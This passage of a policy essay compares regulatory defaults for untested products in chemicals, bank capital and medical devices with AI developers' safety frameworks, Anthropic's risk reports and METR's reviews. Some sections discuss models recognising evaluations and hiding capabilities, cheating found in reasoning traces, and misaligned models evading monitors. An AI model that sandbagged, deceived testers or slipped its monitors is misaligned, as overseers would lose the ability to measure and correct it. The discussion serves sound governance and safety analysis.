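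### Why manufacturers chose not to know

The best-known explanation of this behaviour comes from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, whose *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) mainly blames the courts. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical cannot win a lawsuit without scientific research linking the two. If the manufacturer has done no research, the victim usually has none to use, because nobody else is likely to pay for it. A manufacturer that tests and finds a danger has produced evidence for its opponents, while one that tests thoroughly and finds nothing gets no reliable immunity.

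Markets don't correct this. Wagner cites costs of $2–4 million to test whether one chemical causes cancer, and customers tend to assume products are safe whether or not anyone has tested them. Competitors who sell the same chemical also benefit from a reassuring result without paying for it. A manager who skips the research may be promoted or move to another firm before any harm appears.

Her evidence on the amount of testing comes from a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. It sampled several groups of substances and estimated how many had no toxicity data at all:

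| Substances | Share with no toxicity data |
|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | 38% |
| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Industrial chemicals, at least a million pounds a year | 78% |
| Industrial chemicals, under a million pounds a year | 76% |

Drugs and pesticides generally had to pass tests before sale, and they had the fewest gaps in testing. Companies had tested high-volume industrial chemicals no more often than other industrial chemicals, although more people were probably exposed to the high-volume ones. This suggests that companies responded more to legal duties than to the likely size of the harm. The comparison is imperfect because the groups differ in other ways. For example, a drug company also needs trials to persuade doctors that its product works.

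Wagner distinguishes "preventable" uncertainty, which reasonable research would resolve, from "trans-scientific" uncertainty, which no feasible experiment could resolve. A laboratory can screen a chemical with one or two basic tests, but nobody can ethically feed a suspected poison to thousands of people. She wants courts to make manufacturers responsible for the preventable kind. The same distinction is useful for AI. For many cyberattack skills, it is fair for a default to penalize a developer for missing tests. It is much less fair for nuclear weapons, because the necessary knowledge is classified.

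Her argument also limits what we can conclude from TSCA. American manufacturers faced both a light regulatory default and a liability system that punished them for what they knew, and the figures can't separate the two effects. Wagner (2022) still saw the problem 25 years later, and argues in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate what they have deliberately left unknown, as well as disclose what they know.

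### What Congress changed for new chemicals

Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical if the EPA took no action within the review period. Congress changed the law that year, and the EPA now has to reach a decision on every new chemical. One possible finding is that the information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation. In that case the EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk while the company develops the missing information.

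An order of this kind is close to a provisional tier. It can cap the quantity a company makes, require protective equipment for workers, and set a production volume at which the company must submit test results. Tying the deadline to volume is a good idea that AI regulators could borrow, because it requires the evidence before many people are exposed, however fast the product sells. For an AI system, the trigger could be a number of users.

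The stricter default also made the EPA's speed matter much more. Companies could previously go ahead if the EPA did not object in time, but now a slow review keeps a possibly harmless chemical off the market. A congressional audit of 2017 to 2022 found that the agency typically finished fewer than a tenth of its reviews within the 90 days the law sets.

Existing chemicals can still be sold while the EPA works through its reviews. The reform let the agency order tests without first writing a rule, and removed some of the need to show risk beforehand. But a company whose chemical was on the market in 1976 has kept much of its advantage over a company with a new one. This resembles the AI Act's exemption for systems already on sale.

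### "No data, no market" in Europe

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 and made registration a condition of sale. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must file a dossier on its properties and uses, and larger quantities require more data. REACH gave existing substances staged deadlines instead of a permanent exemption. Companies had to register the largest-volume and most hazardous ones by 1 December 2010, and the smallest-volume ones by 31 May 2018. An unregistered substance could not lawfully stay on the market after its deadline.

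By that last deadline, companies had registered 21,551 substances in nearly 90,000 filings. The deadlines provided the automatic escalation that the bank guidance on provisional models lacks, and they worked on a far larger scale than the American test orders. The European and American totals measure different things, because a registrant can often rely on existing studies or data about a similar substance instead of running new tests. Even so, European companies had to give a regulator whatever they knew, which American companies mostly did not have to do.

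But many of the dossiers did not meet the requirements. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checked more than 1,000 filings from the 2010 deadline, and ChemistryViews reported that 69% did not comply. This share is not an estimate for all filings, because ECHA chose some at random and others because they raised concerns, and about 70% of the checks covered only selected parts of a dossier. A separate study by two German agencies, cited by the Food Packaging Forum, found compliant registrations for only 31% of high-volume chemicals.

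Companies risked little by filing weak data. REACH originally required ECHA to check only 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, and the European Commission (2019) proposed raising this to 20% after years of complaints about quality. The Food Packaging Forum reported that most registrants supplied compliant information once ECHA asked for it. This suggests that the checks work, but it also means that many companies could have supplied better data earlier.

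Progress since then has been steady but slow. In 2025 ECHA completed 214 checks covering 196 substances, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). By then it had checked just over 30% of the substances registered before 2019 in quantities above 100 tonnes a year. Dossiers have improved, but many substances are still waiting for full evaluation, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's summary of ECHA's latest five-year report.

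Some companies ignore the rule altogether. The EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026) reports that, in a targeted inspection of imports, one in three substances in mixtures had no REACH registration. An AI regulator would face the same problem with systems that foreign developers offer online, and it could not stop them at customs.

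After leaving the EU, Britain kept the same rule in its own version of REACH, but it carried over existing registrations and gave companies more time to submit the supporting information. *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, from the British regulator HSE, states that most dossiers still contained little data. As a result, a company can be fully registered in Britain while HSE has almost nothing to evaluate. HSE therefore concentrated its checks on newer substances that did not get the extra time. It completed 13 of these checks, and six led to draft decisions.

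Chemicals are easier to regulate this way than AI systems. A molecule doesn't change, so a good toxicity study from 2010 is still useful today, while a developer may replace an AI model within months. Laboratories also have agreed protocols for many toxicity tests. But there are only a few dozen of the most capable AI models, so a regulator that can't read 90,000 dossiers carefully could read one for each of those models.

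### Companies without a credit rating

Banks must hold capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses, in proportion to the riskiness of their loans. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standard. Under its simpler method, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and holds capital equal to at least 8% of the result. In countries that allow outside credit ratings for this purpose, the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, in the version effective since January 2023, sets these weights for ordinary companies:

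| Company's rating | Risk weight | Minimum capital for a $100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A+ to A− | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 75% | $6 million |
| BB+ to BB− | 100% | $8 million |
| Below BB− | 150% | $12 million |
| Unrated | 100% | $8 million |

The standard treats an unrated company like one rated BB, except for small and medium-sized companies, which it treats separately. A strong company can lower its bank's capital requirement by getting a rating. A company that expects a rating below BB− would raise the requirement by half if it got one, so both the company and its bank have a reason to leave it unrated.

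The incentive is worth $400,000 a year, or 0.4% of the loan, if the extra $4 million of capital costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than its other funding. *Risk-sensitive Basel regulations and firms' access to credit*, by Gopalakrishnan, Jacob and Mohapatra, found an effect of similar size across 52 countries. After the Basel II rules introduced risk-based weights, companies rated B+ or lower paid 0.46 percentage points more for debt relative to higher-rated companies, and their new borrowing fell by about 1.34% of their assets. The study covers companies that had ratings, so it measures the cost of a low rating but not how many companies avoided one by staying unrated.

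Altman and Saunders pointed out the problem before the rules took effect, in *Credit Ratings and the BIS Reform Agenda* (2001). They could find no economic or statistical reason to give unrated companies a lower weight than some rated ones. In a sample of 276 unrated American loans from the late 1990s, the default rate was higher than that of BB loans and lower than that of B loans, which belong in the 150% band. The sample was small and covered only a few years, but it suggests that the unrated group was riskier than the BB companies whose weight it shared. Altman and Saunders proposed replacing the unrated class with banks' own ratings, approved by supervisors. The committee nonetheless proposed keeping the 100% weight in its *Revisions to the Standardised Approach for credit risk* (2015), and that weight is still in force.

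### India's natural experiment

In August 2016, the Reserve Bank of India raised the risk weight to 150% for companies that had dropped their ratings and owed the banking system more than 1 billion rupees, about $15 million at the time. From June 2017, it applied the same weight to all unrated companies that owed more than 2 billion rupees, so large companies could no longer reduce the capital their banks had to hold by avoiding a very bad rating.

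Chavan and Ritadhi (2019), in *Impact of Prudential Regulations for Unrated Exposures on the Rating Behaviour*, measured the response by comparing borrowers just above and just below the 1 billion rupee line. A company that owed 1.02 billion rupees is much like one that owed 0.98 billion, but only the larger borrower faced the new weight. They also compared all borrowers above and below the line, before and after the change. On average, about 8 in 100 rated borrowers lost their rating in a quarter. The rule reduced that number by about 4 in 100 among the larger borrowers, relative to the smaller ones, and the effect lasted two years.

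The halving depends on statistical controls for the borrower, the bank, the industry and the quarter. A plain comparison of quarterly averages gives a reduction of only about 1 in 100. Both researchers also worked for the Reserve Bank, which wrote the rule. But the result near the line also suggests a reduction, and the effect was stronger at public-sector banks, which generally had less capital to spare and so more reason to avoid the higher weight.

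Chavan and Ritadhi also looked at unrated borrowers whose loans had gone bad. About a quarter had once held a rating but lost it before their banks first reported the loan as bad, while about 54% had never had one in the data. The lost ratings fit the suspicion that some borrowers drop their ratings to avoid a downgrade, though a struggling company may also stop paying for ratings to save money.

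Equalising the two weights did not stop companies from dropping their ratings. A company that drops its rating may still save the agency's fee, or hide a downgrade from suppliers and other lenders. AI developers likewise have reasons to avoid a bad test result, such as embarrassment and lawsuits, whatever risk class their systems receive. A regulator that wants every developer to test may therefore need to treat untested systems slightly more strictly than those with bad results, or require testing directly.

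Other rules in the same Basel document are better. When a bank lends to another bank that has no rating, it must assign the borrower to one of three grades itself, with risk weights of 40%, 75% or 150%. A borrower whose minimum regulatory requirements are not public can't get the best grade, so missing information counts against it. A lending bank must also tell its supervisor which rating agencies it will use and use their ratings consistently, so it can't ignore a rating just because it is bad. Advance registration of AI tests would serve the same purpose.

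The comparison with AI is weaker on measurement. Defaults are common enough for statisticians to check whether a risk weight is too low, as Altman and Saunders did, but there is no similar sample of AI-assisted epidemics. A borrower also usually has a fair idea of its own finances before an agency looks at them, whereas a developer may not know what its model can do. The Indian result is therefore better evidence about companies that hide what they suspect than about companies that never looked.

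### New medical devices start in the strictest class

American law puts medical devices into three classes. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, class II covers moderate-risk devices, and class III covers devices that generally need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. A new kind of device falls into class III automatically, without the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) having to show any risk, even if the device is clearly less dangerous than a pacemaker.

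The De Novo route, which Congress created in 1997, lets a company ask for a lower class. The company must show that general rules, such as those on manufacturing and labelling, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, either alone or together with special requirements for that type of device. If the FDA refuses, the device stays in class III. A company with a disappointing result therefore ends up in the same class as one that never applied, though it has spent money.

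Few companies used the route in its first 15 years. A company could request a new class only after the FDA had rejected its claim that the device was similar to an existing one. In 2012 Congress let companies apply directly. Successful requests rose from a handful a year to a few dozen, and now total several hundred. The default classification stayed the same, so the easier procedure probably explains much of the rise, although the number of digital health products was also growing.

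The FDA aims to decide 70% of requests within 150 days, not counting time the company spends answering questions. The whole process commonly takes about a year. The fee is 30% of that for a premarket approval application, which gives companies with a reasonable case another reason to seek the lower class.

The route worked well for IDx-DR, AI software that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, after the company had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. The FDA gave the application priority and decided in about three months. It placed this type of software in class II and required later products to provide clinical performance data too.

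Once a type of device has a class, competitors can use a shorter procedure, 510(k), by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. EyeArt, another program for detecting diabetic eye disease, followed IDx-DR this way in 2020. This spares later companies some work, but the first one pays for evidence that helps its rivals, much as Wagner describes for chemicals.

Companies also respond to the heavy default by arguing that their device is not new. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through 510(k), including most AI devices, while only a few dozen use De Novo. Many of the 510(k) devices are minor variations on existing ones. But DePuy's ASR metal-on-metal hip system also reached the American market this way, without a clinical trial. The company recalled it worldwide in 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received the implants. In 2011 the Institute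 of Medicine, an adviser to the US government, concluded that 510(k) was generally not designed to establish whether devices are safe and effective.

AI regulators should expect the same response to a precautionary default. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, a strict default would give developers more reason to claim that a model is similarly safe to an earlier one. The De Novo route transfers best to AI systems with one purpose and a measurable result, such as a hiring tool. It transfers less well to general-purpose models because they have no equivalent of a retinal photograph with a known correct answer.

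### The price of silence and the quality of the answer

The four rules differ most in what a company gains by having no result:

| Rule | With no result | After a bad result | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA, existing chemicals before 2016 | Sale without a duty to test | Possible restrictions and lawsuits | Often left chemicals untested |
| Basel, unrated companies | 100% weight | 150% weight | Dropped ratings less often in India once both weights were 150% |
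| De Novo, new devices | Class III | Class III | Sought a lower class, or claimed similarity to an older device |
| REACH | No sale after the deadline | Often continued sale, with warnings or restrictions | Registered, often with deficient data |

The gap between the middle columns explains behaviour better than the size of the default burden. An unrated borrower already carries a fairly heavy risk weight, but a weak borrower still gains by staying unrated because a bad rating carries a heavier one. De Novo removes that gain, and REACH reverses it. The strongest evidence comes from India, which changed the gap for some companies but not for similar ones. The contrast between TSCA and REACH is larger but harder to interpret, because Europe and the United States also have different courts and regulatory practices.

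REACH also shows that a company under pressure to submit data may submit poor data. Suppose adequate tests cost €1 million, a weak dossier costs nothing, and the only penalty for being caught with a weak dossier is having to run the tests. If the regulator checks 5% of dossiers, filing a weak one costs €50,000 on average. Checking 20% raises this to €200,000, still far below the €1 million for adequate tests.

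A fine can close the gap if it exceeds €1 million × (1 − s)/s, where s is the share of dossiers the regulator checks, assuming it always recognises a weak one. This minimum is €19 million when the regulator checks 5% of dossiers and €4 million when it checks 20%. If it checks every dossier, it needs no fine in this example, though a company would still gain from delay if it could sell its product in the meantime.

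The FDA avoids that delay by examining De Novo evidence before sale, but patients then wait longer for useful devices. The most capable AI models are few enough, and their possible harm grave enough, to justify checking every dossier before release. For thousands of hiring tools, a regulator could let companies sell once they have filed, inspect a random sample, and set fines high enough to make up for the dossiers it doesn't read.

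## What AI developers have measured, left out and failed to settle

Nobody has run an experiment like the one in India on AI developers, so the evidence on whether they leave risk unmeasured comes from their written frameworks, their admissions and a few outside reviews. Much of it concerns Anthropic, which has disclosed more of its failures than its rivals have.

### Dangers nobody has listed

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for doing so. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on finding previously unknown risks.

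A company can look for unknown risks through open-ended red teaming, in which testers report whatever goes wrong instead of checking for a listed danger. This is difficult to do well but easy to start, so a score of 0% is hard to excuse on technical grounds. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could reach 52% overall just by copying the best practices already in the twelve frameworks.

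The scores are consistent with the prediction that developers will not test for dangers if systems with no known dangers are placed in a light class. But the scores cover only what companies wrote, and a company may search for new dangers without promising to. They also don't distinguish a company that avoids unwelcome discoveries from one that never thought about the matter.

### Late tests, missing documents and a switched-off filter

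Several developers released models in 2025 without the usual safety documents. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model's experimental release, and xAI published one for Grok 4 about six weeks after release. OpenAI published no separate system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

A late document doesn't prove the tests were late, because a company may have finished them before release and written them up afterwards. OpenAI's reason amounts to a classification. The company judged that the model was not among the most capable, and that judgement determined how much evidence outsiders saw.

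Developers may not fully test models they don't plan to release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal system that was somewhat more capable than its Claude Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Model 2 had not undergone the full set of predeployment tests. If a scheme ties testing to public release, a model that only staff use can stay partly untested for as long as the company keeps it. This is a serious weakness when the danger arises inside the company, such as when a model sabotages research or speeds it up.

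The article mainly describes a failure in the safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025, when it put Claude Opus 4 in its high class as a precaution. For the next eleven months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so nobody could find suspicious conversations without going back to the transcripts.

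Anthropic later had another of its models search what these people had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. In February 2026, Anthropic had published a risk rating of "very low" without considering these platforms. It has since raised the rating to "low".

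Nothing suggests that this gap in measurement was deliberate, but it weakens the case that the precautionary default worked in 2025. Anthropic assigned the high class promptly, yet for nearly a year it unknowingly failed to apply some of that class's safeguards to a large group of users.

In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra time let its teams get better performance from the models, and it later lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months. Better tests are a good reason for a delay, but a longer interval would also suit a company that wanted to test less often.

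In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model used to cross the threshold if it could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The company says the new wording fits the danger better, which may be true, since a well-funded team can get some help from many sources. But a developer that changes a threshold just as its models approach it has an interest in the outcome, so an outside body should have to approve the change.

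None of these cases shows a developer refusing to test because it expected a bad result. Such a decision would leave little trace, so its absence from the record is only weak evidence that it never happens. Some behaviour suggests openness instead. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a frequent critic of the company, observes that Anthropic voluntarily disclosed much of the alarming information in its August report.

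### What a test can and cannot rule out

Even a developer that tests everything may not learn a model's risk class. Tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, and small changes in method can greatly change the result. Anthropic found that some of its 2024 evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually see it fail, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a working answer has about a 65% chance of success (1 − 0.9^10).

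A test also becomes less useful once models pass nearly all of it, which researchers call saturation. If an older model solves 97 of 100 tasks and a newer one solves 99, the difference may be chance, and even a far more capable model could solve only one more. A saturated test can still show that a model has at least a certain ability, but it can't show that the model falls short of a higher threshold, so developers first lose the evidence that would support a low risk class.

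This has already happened with AI research, where Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer detected improvements by August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that the company kept its rating of "low" for automated research, but with less confidence. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

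Harder tasks, the obvious remedy, take longer to write and grade, and good open-ended research has no answer key. METR's (2026) preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 used a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. METR had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview.

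A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It may avoid misconduct that it would commit elsewhere, or hide an ability and so score too low on a capability test. In both cases the model appears safer than it is, so running more trials won't correct the error.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common, and models' hidden capabilities stronger, than the company believes. Some evaluations had also leaked into training data, and a mechanism for keeping such material out had failed repeatedly. A model trained on a test may score well without having the general skill, or may recognise the test more easily later.

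Testers can look for deliberate underperformance by reading a model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that helped METR conclude the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The same review caught many cases of cheating. But METR's confidence also depended on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. An outsider might not be able to tell from a model's written reasoning alone whether the developer had trained the model in a way that made that reasoning less honest.

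### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that fixed capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It had hoped that models would cross thresholds clearly, and that this would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models approached thresholds without clearly passing them. The company could apply extra safeguards to its own models on that basis, but "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

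Anthropic's long laboratory trial in biology left the question open, partly because newer models had come out by the time it finished. A slow trial can justify moving current models to a higher risk class, but rarely to a lower one. Suppose a trial takes nine months and the developer releases a better model every three. If the trial shows that the old model gives dangerous help, its three successors probably do too, so a high class is still justified for all of them. If it shows no dangerous help, the result clears a model that few people still use and provides little evidence about its successors.

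A precautionary default copes with this problem, but it keeps the models in the high class, perhaps indefinitely, and removes the developer's reward for paying for a careful trial. A regulator could restore that reward by accepting an old result for a newer model if quick comparison tests show little difference between the two. This works only while the quick tests are unsaturated.

### From fixed safeguards to risk reports

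In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic attributed the change to ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. It acknowledged that it could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

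Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has capability thresholds, but for each one it lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the industry. The recommendations mostly call for a "strong argument" that a particular kind of harm is unlikely, because Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. The company does not commit to following the recommendations if its competitors do not.

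Its main commitment is now to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence about the models, the safeguards, the remaining risk and why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy approve the report. If the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it.

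The new format has advantages for a system whose risk is unclear, because a report can describe conflicting evidence and explain how the company weighed it, whereas a threshold gives only a yes or no. Anthropic used this freedom in August when it raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that models pursue harmful goals of their own, from "very low" to "low". It said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but it wanted to reflect its uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Raising the rating was a modest precaution. Regular reporting was also useful because it led to the correction of February's verdict.

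However, a rating of "low" doesn't trigger a fixed set of safeguards as ASL-3 did. With risk reports, the company decides how to respond after seeing the evidence, while under pressure to keep up with competitors, so it loses the benefit of committing in advance.

The critic Nathan Calvin objected that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the change as necessary flexibility. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a fair argument against promising to stop whatever others do, but a much weaker one against fixed duties that a company can meet alone, such as completing a full set of tests before its staff use a model.

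The burden of proof also shifted. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could rule that out. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated research is met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. The two wordings usually give the same answer, but they can give opposite ones when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for AI research at Anthropic by the autumn of 2026.

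### The dispute over the AI research threshold

This threshold is meant to identify when AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically. Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet it. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and twice the rate it would otherwise expect. In the second case, automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

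"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, ordinary progress in a year is a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain from better algorithms, which together make 9×. Doubling the rate would bring 9 × 9 = 81× in a year.

Anthropic had trouble defining the threshold. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant a doubling of overall progress, not of researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Its reason is that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The change also makes the threshold easier to check, because nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. But it excludes a case that someone reading the earlier policy might have counted.

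In its first risk report, in February, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and thought it did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey's sample was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evaluations suggested that the model couldn't automate a key field, as did the lack of any public report that it had.

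Survey answers matter here because a small change in them can change the class. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which faster researchers speed up algorithmic progress only by the square root of their own speed-up, since they also need computing power for experiments. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic. Combining her assumption with the example in the policy, in which algorithms provide half of ordinary progress, gives these results:

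| Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 9× | 3× | 2× |
| 12× | about 3.5× | about 2.2× |

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12×, which would put the company above the threshold. If they overestimated it threefold, the true figure is 4×, which would put the company well below the threshold. The effect of a staff speed-up on overall progress is also uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a 4× speed-up would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast, not 1.5. Cotra adds that researchers need an ever larger speed-up to sustain the same pace, because new ideas become harder to find.

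The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. The company reported that its research had become significantly faster, with Claude writing a large majority of the code it merged, but that progress was not yet twice as fast.

METR published two documents on 5 November after a much closer look. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before the risk is high.

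The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also covers the following months. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range for the twofold estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. The main public measure was Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

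That range explains why capable people could disagree without misreading the data. An assessor who uses the best estimate would place Anthropic almost exactly at the threshold of 2, and one who uses the upper end would place it far above. One who waits for proof, meaning that even the lower end is above 2, would not yet have it. Cotra read the findings and the policy together and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Her reading seems the better one for October, because under the policy it is enough that Anthropic observes "or expects" a doubled rate and that automation is a plausible cause, but the evidence for July is thinner.

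Anthropic moved in the same direction within days. In early November, it wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, the amended prospectus of 10 November stated that the company had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on expected future progress and overall acceleration, not on the observed capabilities of its current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 left it uncertain whether that model itself meets the threshold.

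Version 3.4 requires a full external review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that the company concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. A determination about the company's future progress does not obviously make any present model highly capable. Anthropic could reasonably argue that the review is not yet required, though the opposite reading is equally reasonable. The company should say which models the determination covers, since otherwise it has crossed a threshold without classifying any model as highly capable.

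### Assessors inside the company

Disputes like this one are the strongest argument for letting outsiders work inside a developer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

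METR's work with the company during 2026 shows how much the terms can vary:

| Review | What the reviewers had | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus ten business days of model access | Could review and edit the text, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment section of the August report, October | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
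| AI research acceleration, November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Full external review under version 3.4 | The report, redacted only for legal reasons | Can bar disclosure of confidential information |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight and expected later reviews to have different terms. The later terms gave reviewers better access, but in November readers could check less of the reasoning. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and state whether they depended on removed evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. But a reader who doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration has to trust METR's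 judgment.

Anthropic said it removed information that could accelerate other AI developers. This protects its business, but it is also a legitimate safety concern, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could hasten the acceleration people fear. A public authority could receive the unredacted assessment in confidence, which would allow outside scrutiny without making those details public. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full report and supports using a subpoena to get it.

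Unlike a bank examiner, who reports to a supervisor that can restrict a bank, METR can only publish its opinion. If METR thinks a model has crossed a threshold and Anthropic disagrees, Anthropic's classification stands. Under version 3.4, Anthropic also selects the reviewers, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them and they cannot have a financial interest in the company. This arrangement is better than an ordinary consulting contract but weaker than having a regulator assign the reviewers.

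Better access also doesn't guarantee an answer. In November, METR saw far more than any outsider had before, but much of the removed evidence still had several plausible interpretations. Embedded assessors can reveal that a company skipped a test or played down a result. They help less when everyone has the same evidence but can't tell what it means, so a scheme that uses them still needs a default for those cases.

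### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for hazardous installations. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests or other evidence. If a supporting claim fails, reviewers can see which part of the argument also fails.

In the misalignment section of its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It also claims that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if the models were misaligned, and that it has considered the relevant threats sufficiently well.

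Layers of this kind can support a convincing argument even when the evidence for each is imperfect. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a 20% chance that monitoring would fail to stop it. If the failures are independent, the chance that the model is misaligned and monitoring fails is 1%. But a model that is good at hiding its goals from testers may also be good at avoiding monitors. If monitoring fails in every case where the tests missed the misalignment, the chance is 5%, however good monitoring is on average. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that the failures are independent, as well as for each claim.

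A safety case is attractive for an unassessed system because missing evidence counts against the developer. Saturated tests can't support the claim that a model lacks an ability, so the developer has to find other evidence or rely on safeguards. A conventional scheme with fixed tests may let the model through because the model never failed a test. In this respect a safety case is a form of the rule-out standard, but the developer can argue that a dangerous ability is safely contained instead of showing that it is absent.

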